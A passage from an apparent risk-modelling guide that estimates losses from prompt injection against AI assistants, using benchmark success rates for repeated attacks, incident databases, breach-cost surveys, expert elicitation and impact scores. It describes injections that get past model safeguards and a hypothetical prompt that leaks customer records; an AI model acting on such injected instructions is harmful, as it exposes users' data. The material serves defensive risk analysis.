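A red team that sends each scripted attack once measures how often a single attempt works, but a real attacker who fails can try again. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

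If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts is far lower, at 63%, probably because some targets in the benchmark resist nearly every attack while others fail early. Touzet and colleagues' point about attackers who learn suggests that the estimate would instead be too low, but differences between targets seem to have outweighed any learning in this benchmark. An analyst cannot work out the rate for a persistent attacker from the rate for one attempt and has to measure it.

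The simplest way to handle repeated attempts is to count campaigns, meaning all the attempts by one attacker on one target. The attack frequency is then the number of campaigns a year, and the success rate is the chance that a campaign of a given length succeeds. The number and length of campaigns can greatly change the expected loss. With the Opus 4.5 rates, 20 attackers who each try once produce 0.94 successes a year and an expected loss of about $151,000. Two attackers who each try ten times make the same number of attempts but produce 0.67 successful campaigns and a loss of $108,000. If the 20 attacks are really 20 people who each try 100 times, 12.6 campaigns succeed and the expected loss is about $2 million.

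Published rates for 2026 models vary just as widely. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of a model. A later VentureBeat article does the same for Opus 4.8. Along with the figures from The Decoder, they give this picture of prompt injection:

| Model and setting | Success rate | Reported by |
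|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% across 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% for one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, browser, safeguards | 0.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
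| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |

An analyst who borrows a prompt injection success rate from such a table has to match the model, the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts. One model's rate went from 0% to 78.6% when the testers moved from coding to a graphical interface, and safeguards cut the rate for the Opus 4.8 browser agent by a factor of 63. The analyst also has to check the unit, because Anthropic reports some results per attempt and others per scenario, where a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt works. If testers make ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and break five scenarios once each, the rate is 0.4% per attempt but 3.9% per scenario. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 instead gives a robustness score, where higher is better, so using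 it as the attack success rate in a simulation would make a robust model look vulnerable.

### Attack frequency

A company's own logs are the best source for attack frequency. Suppose the assistant has a filter that flags suspicious messages, and over six months staff confirm that eight of the flagged messages are real injections. In tests, the filter catches 80% of known injections, so the actual number is about 8 / 0.80 = 10, or 20 a year. Because eight is a small count, the true average rate could be quite different from 20. If every average rate was equally likely before the count, the plausible rates now follow a gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate as the beta distribution does for a proportion. There is a 90% probability that the rate is between 12 and 36 attempts a year. The simulation can draw each run's average rate from this distribution, just as it would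 from an expert's range.

The 80% is the weakest part of this calculation. Testers measured it with injections they already knew, and the filter probably catches a smaller share of new ones, so the estimate of 20 a year may be too low.

Frequency and success rate also have to be measured from the same point in the system. If the frequency includes every injection that reaches the filter, the success rate must be that of the whole system with the filter on. If it includes only the injections that get past the filter, the success rate must be that of the model behind it. Combining the first frequency with the second rate ignores the filter, and combining the second frequency with the first rate counts it twice. For a safeguard as effective as the one on the Opus 4.8 browser agent, the estimate would be off by a factor of about 60.

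A new system has no logs, so analysts use public records of incidents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Misuse accounted for 81 cases (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain problems for seven (5%). These shares may help analysts notice a scenario they have missed, but they do not measure how often attacks occur.

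Part of the problem is that the categories include more than attacks on AI systems. Misuse covers prompt injection, but also deepfakes and disinformation, in which somebody uses an AI system to harm other people. Unreliable outputs are errors that involve no attacker. The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it omits failed attacks and those that victims kept quiet. Huwyler suspects that this kind of reporting bias caused the low counts for bias and for drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes).

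Even with perfect categories, an incident count would be only the top line of a fraction:

attempts per system = reported incidents / (number of systems × success rate × share reported)

Suppose that the 81 misuse incidents were all attacks on 10,000 similar systems, that 5% of attempts succeed and that victims report 10% of successful attacks. Each system then faced 1.6 attempts. If victims report only 1%, each faced 16. Nobody knows the share reported, so the estimated attack frequency rests on an assumption even though it is calculated from an incident count. The period is also unclear. Huwyler dates the incidents to 2019–2025 in one place and to 30 May–17 November 2025 in another, which gives either 19 or 284 incidents a year.

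Surveys of breached companies have a similar flaw. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five of the 602 organisations surveyed reported an attack on their AI models or applications. But all 602 had suffered a data breach, so this is not the chance that an ordinary company will be attacked. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, and a fifth of those breaches involve an attack on AI, the annual probability of a breach involving such an attack is 2%.

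The same survey has other percentages that are easy to mistake for this one. One in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning the attackers used AI, whatever system they attacked. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports from the survey that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, the use of AI tools by staff without approval. Neither figure belongs in an estimate of prompt injections against a company's own assistant.

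If the logs are empty and no public count fits, the analyst has to assume an attack frequency. That assumption can soon be replaced, because a few months of logs after launch will usually give a better figure than any public source.

### Loss per successful attack

A company's own past incident costs are the best basis for estimating severity, but few companies have suffered enough attacks on AI systems to use them. Most analysts use a breach-cost survey instead. IBM (2026) reports a global average of $4.99 million per breach between March 2025 and February 2026. For attacks on AI systems, the averages are $6.07 million for model inversion, in which the attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. AI-enabled breaches also cost about $6 million on average, so an analyst can easily use the wrong figure by mistake.

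Even the right figure, $5.89 million, is far too high for the assistant. It is about 37 times the $161,000 average in the model, mainly because the survey covers injections that became data breaches at organisations large enough to take part, while most successful injections against a customer-service assistant would expose a few order records or produce an undeserved refund. If the company entered it as the severity of every successful injection, its expected loss would be nearly $6 million a year. The survey average is better suited to a separate, rarer scenario in which an injection leads to a full breach.

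The average may not be very precise either. About a fifth of the 602 organisations, or roughly 120, reported an attack on AI, and these are divided among several types of attack. Suppose 30 of them had prompt injections, and their costs varied about as much as in the assistant's log-normal distribution. The average would then have a standard error of about 23%, or $1.4 million, so the difference between $6.07 million and $5.89 million could easily be due to chance.

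The survey is more useful as a check for missing costs. Detection and escalation and lost business made up 63% of the cost of the breaches. The assistant's scenario includes only notification costs and refunds. If its costs follow the same pattern, the full loss is about 2.7 times what the analyst counted.

### Bug bounties as a substitute

A bug bounty is a payment a company offers outsiders for finding and reporting a vulnerability. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used bounties to express AI agents' abilities in dollars. They collected 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real software systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485, and tested whether agents could find, exploit and repair them. One vulnerability in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another organisation's projects.

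The one advantage of bounties as a measure of loss is that the company that runs the software has examined the vulnerability and put a price on it. But the price is for a report, and it depends on the company's budget and on how little researchers will accept. A company that pays $1,000 to learn of a flaw presumably expects to lose more than that if the flaw stays open, so the bounty is at best a rough lower limit on the loss. The highest bounty in the benchmark is less than 1% of IBM's average for a prompt injection breach. Within a single company's programme, bounties can help to rank vulnerabilities by seriousness. An analyst who uses a bounty as a severity value should label it as assumed, because nobody measured a loss.

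### Lookalike distributions

When data on an AI system are missing, there may be data on something similar. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing the distribution of a comparable process that doesn't use AI. For example, if a warehouse replaces conventional picking machines with AI-driven robots, the analyst starts with the known distribution for the machines and adjusts it for AI in one of two ways.

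One way is to add a heavy tail. With a small probability ε, the simulation draws the value from a heavy-tailed distribution instead of the borrowed one. For the assistant, the borrowed data might be the costs of past account hijackings, in which outsiders obtained the same kind of order records. Suppose that these costs follow the log-normal distribution with a mean of $161,000, and that the analyst sets ε at 5%. For the extreme cases, Perrier suggests a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes values above a threshold. Its mean is

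threshold + scale / (1 − ξ)

where the shape parameter ξ controls how slowly the tail thins out. With a threshold and scale of $500,000 each and ξ at 0.5, an extreme case costs $1.5 million on average, and the overall mean severity rises to about $228,000. With ξ at 0.8, the overall mean is about $303,000. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies and the mean is infinite. Perrier leaves the choice of ε and ξ to expert judgement. The result therefore combines measured data on ordinary losses with assumed numbers for the rare ones, and the record needs a separate line for each.

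The other way is to start with the borrowed distribution unchanged, refit it as data on the AI system arrive, and use a statistical test to check whether its shape still fits. This works well for data such as picking times, because a robot produces thousands of them, but less well for attacks. After five or ten incidents, a test will rarely reject any reasonable shape, and the very large losses that determine the tail will probably not have happened yet.

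### Asking experts

For the inputs that remain, somebody has to make a judgement, and a structured procedure makes that judgement more reliable. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure used at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Their models cover the misuse of AI, such as criminals who use a language model to write malware, and not attacks on AI systems. Experts therefore estimate how an attacker's chances change with the ability of the AI model. The method of questioning works equally well for attacks on AI. It follows a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

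1. Break the scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of passing each step and the damage.
2. Give the experts the available evidence, including past rates and incident reports, along with a short exercise in estimating probabilities.
3. Ask each expert to work alone and give four numbers for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They also write down their reasons.
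4. Bring the experts together to discuss the differences, with experienced forecasters asking questions.
5. Let each expert revise the numbers, again alone.
6. Fit a distribution to each expert's final answers and combine the experts in the simulation.

The fourth number in step 3 helps prevent the kind of overconfidence that led to an estimate of $161,000 in the earlier log-normal example, when the mean severity was $622,000.

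In step 6, the simulation picks one expert at random in each run and takes every input from that expert. This prevents combinations that no expert believes. Suppose one expert expects 100 clumsy attempts a year with a 1% success rate, and another expects five skilled ones with a 20% success rate. Both expect one success a year. Averaging the frequencies and success rates separately gives 52.5 attempts at 10.5%, or about 5.5 successes a year.

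Murray and colleagues fit beta distributions to probabilities. For quantities such as costs, they use the PERT distribution, which is related to the beta and is defined by a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. The choice of shape is an assumption, and it affects the mean. With the same three values, the assistant's original triangular distribution has a mean of $120,000, while a PERT distribution has a mean of $85,000.

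An analyst who uses this method to estimate annual losses has to set a separate range for the loss per incident, because the experts' ranges describe only their uncertainty about an average. Experts might be 90% sure that injections cost between $100,000 and $250,000 on average, although a single injection can cost anything from $20,000 to $500,000 or more. Using the narrower range for each incident would leave the worst incidents out of the simulation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

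They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and an expert who can spot a false number may still be unable to supply an accurate one.

The procedure takes a lot of work. For the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one ransomware scenario, each expert made up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten variables at five levels of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some also gave narrow ranges even when their best guess was far from everyone else's. The correlation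 between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so for some experts a narrow range was a poor sign that the others agreed.

### Language models as estimators

To save time, the companion study also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the same questions in the roles of five cybersecurity experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Because these differences added up, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

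The close match on probabilities is less useful than it appears for rare attacks. If the 6% means percentage points, the typical gap is larger than the assistant's success rate. The study also measured agreement with nine people on one scenario, and those people may be wrong.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did. This may be because five roles played by one model vary less than five people, so their closer agreement does not justify a narrower range in a simulation. They were also inconsistent. When told that an AI model could solve a harder task as well as the easier ones, they sometimes predicted that it would help attackers less than a model that could solve only the easier ones. A language model may be a cheap way to get first estimates and to find the inputs that most need human attention, but its answers are still assumed inputs, even when they closely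 match an expert's.

### The finished record

A calculation that combines measured and assumed numbers produces an assumed result, so the record should list the parts separately. For the assistant, it might look like this:

| Input | Value | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed injections | 8 in six months | The company's logs | Measured |
| Share that the filter catches | 80% | Tests with known injections | Measured for known techniques, assumed for new ones |
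| Success rate | 5.4% (3.1% to 8.3%) | 200 different red-team attacks, one attempt each | Measured |
| Ordinary cost of a success | $161,000 on average | Past account hijackings | Measured on a similar attack |
| Chance of an extreme cost | 5% | Analyst's judgement | Assumed |
| Size of an extreme cost | $1.5 million on average | Analyst's judgement | Assumed |

The labels can change. If the company replaces the language model behind the assistant, the 5.4% describes the old system, so the success rate becomes an assumed input until the red team repeats its tests.

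## Choose between money and a bounded impact score

The record for the customer-service assistant gives severity in dollars. Many assessments of threats to AI systems instead score harm from 0 to 1 or 0 to 10, partly because some harms have no obvious price. The model of the rented vehicles, for example, left deaths out of the company's losses. A score also lets an analyst put a biased hiring tool, a leaked database and a misread stop sign on the same list, and an engineer can assign one in a minute without cost data.

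The best-known scale of this kind is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is adapting it to AI agents as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP presented a draft in November 2025 and expected to release version 1.0 in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026. AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adjusts it for what the agent can do, the threat it faces and the safeguards around it. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the result stays between 0 and 10, so a flaw that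 CVSS already rates 9.8 can gain at most 0.2, however much freedom the agent has.

Similar scales are appearing for other AI threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed one for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to use and the capability an attacker gains.

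Scores like these can help a security team decide what to fix first. They cause problems when a simulation averages them, and the size of the problem depends on how the scale is bounded. Some scales cap losses at the top value. Others convert losses to scores using a curve that flattens near the top. With many scales, people choose a category, such as low, medium or high, and its rank becomes the score.

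### Cutting off the largest losses

Suppose the severity of a successful attack is log-normal with a median of $100,000 and a σ of 2. This spread is much wider than that of the assistant, whose σ was 0.98. About 90% of losses fall between $3,700 and $2.7 million, and the mean is $100,000 × e², or about $739,000. The analyst scores impact on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means a loss of $1 million or more.

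The mean of a capped log-normal loss is

capped mean = m × Φ((ln(c/M) − σ²) / σ) + c × (1 − Φ(ln(c/M) / σ))

where M is the median, m is the uncapped mean, c is the cap, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the contribution of losses below the cap, and the second is the cap times the share of losses that reach it. Here the two terms are

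$739,000 × 0.198 + $1,000,000 × 0.125 ≈ $271,000

The cap removes 63% of the expected loss. If each run simulates one successful attack, one run in eight reaches the cap, and the average score is 2.7 out of 10.

A cap can also reverse the ranking of two threats. An attack that always costs $300,000 scores 3.0, so it ranks above this one, although its expected loss is less than half as large. The cap also makes safeguards look less useful. A safeguard that halves every loss saves about $369,000 per successful attack, but the capped simulation shows a saving of only $90,000. A cap hides much of the value of faster detection in the same way.

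The analyst should always report the share of runs at the cap, because a large share shows that the average depends on where the scale happens to end. A small share is less informative, as these cases with a median of $100,000 show:

| σ | Cap | Runs at the cap | Capped mean | Uncapped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $1 million | 0.9% | $157,000 | $161,000 |
| 2 | $1 million | 12.5% | $271,000 | $739,000 |
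| 2 | $10 million | 1.1% | $564,000 | $739,000 |
| 2 | $100 million | 0.03% | $713,000 | $739,000 |

About 1% of runs reach the cap in both the first and third rows, but the cap removes 3% of the mean in one and 24% in the other. It is safest to draw the loss in dollars, apply the cap afterwards, and report both means. An analyst who asked the experts only for scores can't do this, because nobody estimated how bad a score of 10 could be.

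A contract may actually cap the company's liability, for example at $1 million per incident. If the estimate is meant to cover only the company's own losses, the model should include that cap. The correct expected loss is then $271,000, and the company's customers bear the rest.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a cap for a different purpose. They sort the AI agents of a financial institution into three tiers of risk, partly by the tools each agent can use. A tool that only reads internal data counts 0.5, and one that takes an irreversible action, such as a wire transfer, counts 5. The total can't exceed 20. One agent in their example indexes logs with 60 read-only tools, so its raw tool score of 30 becomes 20. The overall score is

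0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

which is 9.2 for this agent and puts it in the lowest tier. Simply adding the raw tool score to impact times autonomy would have given 32, among the highest scores in the inventory.

This is only weak evidence for the cap, because most of the effect comes from the weights. Without the cap, the weighted score would be 13.2, which is still in the lowest tier. Only one of the 17 agents in the example reaches the cap, and Narayanan and Nagaraj describe its value of 20 as a design parameter that an institution would have to calibrate. The cap is a reasonable way to stop a long list of harmless tools from dominating the ranking. But it also gives an agent with four wire-transfer tools the same score as one with 40, so in a loss estimate every wire-transfer tool after the fourth would add no risk.

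### How heavy the tail is

The effect of a cap depends mainly on how much of the average comes from rare, very large losses. Studies of past cyber incidents suggest that much of it does. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) examined 994 cyber losses from a database of operational losses and found an average of about $40 million and a median of less than $2 million. A log-normal distribution with that ratio has a σ of about 2.5, so the σ of 2 in the example is not extreme. However, the database covers only publicly reported losses of at least $100,000, so it leaves out the small incidents that most companies experience.

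Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, instead counted the personal records lost in each breach. They found that the chance of losing more than V records falls in proportion to V^−0.7 for large breaches. A distribution with this tail has an infinite mean, as does a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1 or more. Capping the loss makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends more on the cap than on the data, because it roughly doubles each time the analyst raises the cap tenfold, however high the cap already is.

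*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, described breach sizes. The two distributions can look alike over the range of past breaches and still give different predictions for the next very large one. The number of records is also an imperfect proxy for financial loss, since a breach of a million records seldom costs a thousand times as much as a breach of a thousand.

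None of these studies is about attacks on AI systems. But if an attacker uses prompt injection to extract a company's customer database through a chatbot, the company must notify the same customers and face the same regulators as after any other breach. An analyst who has no better data for such a scenario should assume a heavy tail, even though the average then takes many more runs to stabilize.

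### Curves that flatten

A curve can keep every score below the top without cutting anything off. A common choice is

score = 1 − e^(−loss/s)

where s sets how quickly the curve flattens. With s at $1 million, a loss of $1 million scores 0.63, $3 million scores 0.95 and $30 million scores almost exactly 1. The log-normal loss in the example has an average score of 0.227. Reading that score back off the curve gives a loss of $257,000, even further below the true mean than the result of the hard cap. No run sits exactly at the top, so the share of runs at the cap gives no warning.

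Logarithmic scales cause a similar error even if they have no upper limit. If each point stands for ten times the loss of the point below, the average score in the example corresponds to $100,000, which is the median loss.

The most elaborate use of a flattening curve for AI threats is a framework by Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*. They sorted more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection and training data poisoning. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents it has, and an impact from 1 to 5. The curve turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

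U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25)

The curve flattens as the product of likelihood and impact rises. U increases by 0.45 when the product goes from 0 to 5, but by only 0.04 when it goes from 20 to 25. High-risk combinations therefore do not "escalate disproportionately", as Muhammad and colleagues write. The curve is also not risk-averse, as they describe it. A certain product of 12.5 scores 0.78, while an even chance of 25 or 0 scores 0.48 on average, so the gamble ranks as the smaller risk. A curve that expressed aversion to large losses would get steeper as the product rises.

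The final score is a weighted sum of U, which has a weight of 0.35, and five ratings that share the remaining weight: the sensitivity of the system's use, its regulatory tier, its technical exposure, its public reach and the risk left after safeguards. For a general-purpose chatbot, these five ratings are the same for all 29 groups and contribute 0.438 to every score. The scores lie between 0.438 and 0.770, so no threat to the chatbot can reach the "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85. For a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the suggested ratings contribute 0.563, so even a threat with a likelihood of zero would count as "moderate". The regulatory rating is higher for systems under stricter oversight, including externally audited ones, so introducing an audit can raise the risk score.

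CORTEX then runs a Monte Carlo simulation that redraws the ratings in each run but does not simulate attacks. It draws likelihood and impact from within 10% of their assigned values, and the other five ratings from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. For prompt injection, the median score across 1,000 runs is 0.755 and the 90th percentile is 0.771.

The runs in CORTEX differ only because the analyst might have rated the system slightly differently. Unlike the assistant's simulated runs, they do not represent different years, so the 90th percentile does not describe a bad year. The spread also comes almost entirely from the standard deviations assumed for the five ratings. These alone would give the final score a standard deviation of 0.010, compared with 0.011 to 0.015 in the published results. Using the framework's default of 10,000 runs would not make these assumptions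 any better supported.

Even so, the published spreads don't quite match the stated inputs. Two of the groups, missing audit trails and failures to escalate a problem to a human, have identical inputs but standard deviations of 0.0113 and 0.0150. With 1,000 runs, simulation error in a standard deviation is about 2%, so the two simulations must have differed in some way not described in the paper.

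One sound use of a composite score's spread is to test whether a threat's tier is stable. Six of the 29 groups score 0.705, just above the 0.70 boundary between "moderate" and "high". With the stated spreads, each would fall below it in about four runs out of ten. A company that gives "high" threats a larger budget should know that small differences in judgement can change the label.

### Ranks used as numbers

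Many assessments don't measure loss. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) rates each threat to an AI agent that monitors a computer network as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) for likelihood, impact and exploitability, then multiplies the three ratings. In the paper's examples, a threat rated 3, 3 and 1 scores 9 and is a high priority, while one rated 2, 2 and 2 scores 8 and deserves moderate attention.

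The order of these two threats depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The ratings "low", "medium" and "high" only give an order, and nothing about the agent makes medium worth exactly twice as much as low. If medium counted as 2.1, the second threat would score 9.3 and come first. The scores are also coarse, because three ratings from 1 to 3 have only ten possible products. The ten threats in the study have only four different scores: 27, 18, 12 and 9. A score of 9 is the lowest in that table, even though it was the example of a high priority.

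The product of three ranks has no unit, so an average of such products cannot be an expected loss. Murray and colleagues also multiply their factors, but theirs are attempts per year, a probability and a dollar amount, so the product is in dollars per year.

Cox extended his criticism of risk formulas to ranked categories in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. Suppose a matrix counts probabilities below 50% a year and losses below $500,000 as low. One threat has a 10% chance of costing $650,000, and another has a 40% chance of costing $350,000. The matrix rates the first as medium, because its loss is high, and the second as low. But the second has the larger expected loss, at $140,000 a year compared with $65,000. Cox showed that when frequent threats tend to be mild and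 rare ones severe, which is common in security, a matrix can rank threats less accurately than random ranking would.

Adding ratings causes different errors. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assessed 57 threats to a widely used standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. They used Microsoft's DREAD method, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 each and adds the ratings. A threat that is easy to find, exploit and repeat can score 30 out of 50, which counts as "high", even if it does no damage and affects nobody. The damage rating depends only on the type of harm, with 5 for disclosure of information and 10 for destruction of the system, so a leak of ten records gets the same damage rating as a leak of ten million.

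*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews an AI developer's framework that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying three factors: frequency, duration plus speed of onset, and detectability plus predictability. The reviewers could not tell how the developer scores each part. The developer describes the second factor as severity, but the formula has no term for how many people a hazard harms or how much it costs.

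### Scores compared with recorded costs

Scores could still be useful if they tended to rank costlier incidents higher. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, using a severity score from a machine learning model trained on software vulnerability data. For 87 cases in the AI Incident Database with recorded costs, the rank correlation between score and cost was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7.

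Foundjem and colleagues also report a Kendall's τ of 0.42, a measure based on pairs of cases. If few cases are tied, the score ranks the costlier of two randomly chosen incidents higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That makes the score useful for sorting incidents. But a rank correlation would be the same whether the worst incident cost ten or ten thousand times as much as the typical one, so it gives no way to turn scores into dollars.

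Two other results from the same test deserve less weight. The learned score had a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.63, with CVSS scores, but some agreement was inevitable because the model's training target was calculated from CVSS. The paper also reports an overlap of 0.78 between the ten highest-scoring cases and the ten costliest, but it defines overlap as the number of shared cases divided by ten, which can only give multiples of 0.1.

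The best evidence for scores as a sorting aid comes from a two-week trial that Foundjem and colleagues ran at a security operations centre with 16 analysts. Each alert went to one of three queues based on its learned score. Across 412 incidents, the average time until an analyst first acted fell from 37 to 28 minutes, with no significant change in the rate of false alarms. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the centre prevented more harm.

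A team that adopts a scoring system also has to decide what to sort by. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares several systems on software vulnerabilities. The impact scores of two versions of CVSS had a rank correlation of 0.82. A system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw agreed only moderately with CVSS, and one that recommends how urgently to act agreed only weakly with the others. The systems measure different things, so a high score in one may not mean a high score in another. The comparison does not establish which system best predicts losses.

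### Sort with scores, simulate in units

It is practical to use scores to choose which scenarios to simulate, then run the simulation in dollars. Embrace The Red's blog post *Red Teaming and Monte Carlo Simulations* gives the simplest reason, which is that two flaws scoring 5.0 each do not add up to one scoring 10.0. Expected losses in dollars can be added. The post suggests describing a flaw by the chance and cost of its exploitation, such as a 40% chance in the next three months at a cost between $1,000 and $90,000. If that cost range is a 90% range, a log-normal fit gives an average cost of about $24,000 and an expected loss of about $9,700. Two such flaws have an expected loss of about $19,400, which a manager can compare with the price of fixing them.

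For harms without a price, the analyst can count the customers whose records leak, the patients who receive a wrong diagnosis or the hours without service. These counts have no artificial top value, and the simulation can record them in the same runs as the dollar losses. One simulated year for the assistant might contain two successful injections, $205,000 in costs and 1,400 exposed customers. The full simulation gives the company two exceedance curves, one for costs and one for exposed customers.

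If the company wants a single total, it has to assign a dollar value to each exposed customer, beyond the costs already counted. At $50 each, the 1,400 customers would add $70,000 to that year's loss. The company should record the $50 as an assumption, so that anyone who disagrees with it can change it and rerun the simulation. A score from 0 to 10 also depends on this kind of judgement, but the reader can't see it.

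## Model detection and response times

Many attacks keep doing harm until somebody stops them, but drawing one dollar severity for each successful attack treats the harm as if it happened all at once. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes the customer-service assistant reveal other customers' order records, and runs a script that sends it repeatedly. Staff take an average of 24 hours to discover the leak and another 6 hours to block it. The loss depends on how many records leak in that time, so the company can reduce it by discovering and blocking leaks faster, even if just as many attacks succeed.

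The detection time, D, runs from the start of the attack to its discovery. The response time, R, runs from discovery to containment, when the attack can do no more harm. The attack therefore lasts T = D + R. If it does harm at a rate of r(t) dollars per hour after t hours, the loss is

loss = F + ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

The integral adds up the harm done in each hour, and F is any cost that a successful attack causes however short it is, such as legal advice. For each successful attack, the simulation draws D and R and calculates the loss from them, instead of drawing a severity directly. The analyst also has to decide how the rate r changes over time, which largely determines the estimated value of faster detection.

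### Steady harm

If the script copies records at a constant rate, the loss is F + r × (D + R). At $1,000 an hour, with F at zero, the expected loss is $30,000. Halving the mean detection time to 12 hours cuts it to $18,000 (40%), while halving the mean response time to 3 hours cuts it to $27,000 (10%). The shapes of the two distributions, and any tendency for slow detection and slow response to occur together, affect the percentiles of the loss but not its average.

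A fixed cost makes the same savings a smaller share of the expected loss. With F at $70,000, halving the detection time still saves $12,000, but that is now 12% of the expected loss.

As with the amateur and professional attackers, multiplying averages gives the wrong expected loss if attackers who copy faster also stay hidden longer. Suppose half of them take $200 an hour for 10 hours and the other half take $1,800 an hour for 50 hours. The average rate is still $1,000 an hour and the average duration is still 30 hours, but the expected loss is $46,000, not $30,000.

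### Harm that levels off

A leak stops doing new harm once the attacker has copied the whole database. The flattening curve used for impact scores can represent this, with time in place of loss and a maximum of 10:

harm = 10 × (1 − e^(−kT))

With k at 0.1 per hour, the first hour adds almost a full point and the thirtieth adds about 0.05. Suppose that D and R each follow an exponential distribution, which suits an event that is equally likely in any hour as long as it hasn't happened yet. The average score then has a simple formula, where μ_D and μ_R are the mean detection and response times:

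expected score = 10 × (1 − 1 / ((1 + kμ_D) × (1 + kμ_R)))

With a mean detection time of 24 hours and a mean response time of 6 hours, the average score is 10 × (1 − 1 / (3.4 × 1.6)), or 8.2. Halving the mean detection time gives 7.2, and halving the mean response time gives 7.7. Entering the average duration of 30 hours directly into the curve would give 9.5, which is too high because short attacks lower the average score more than long ones raise it.

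The same improvement in detection that cut the steady loss by 40% cuts this score by only 12%. The lower figure is credible if the curve is there because the attacker runs out of records within a day or two, since stopping the leak after 18 hours instead of 30 would then save few of them. If the harm continues at $1,000 an hour and the curve is there only to keep scores below 10, the 12% figure leaves out most of the gain.

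### Harm that grows

Some attacks speed up. Other people may copy the wording that works, or a compromised agent may pass hostile instructions on to other agents. If the hourly harm starts at r₀ and grows at a rate g, the loss is

loss = (r₀ / g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

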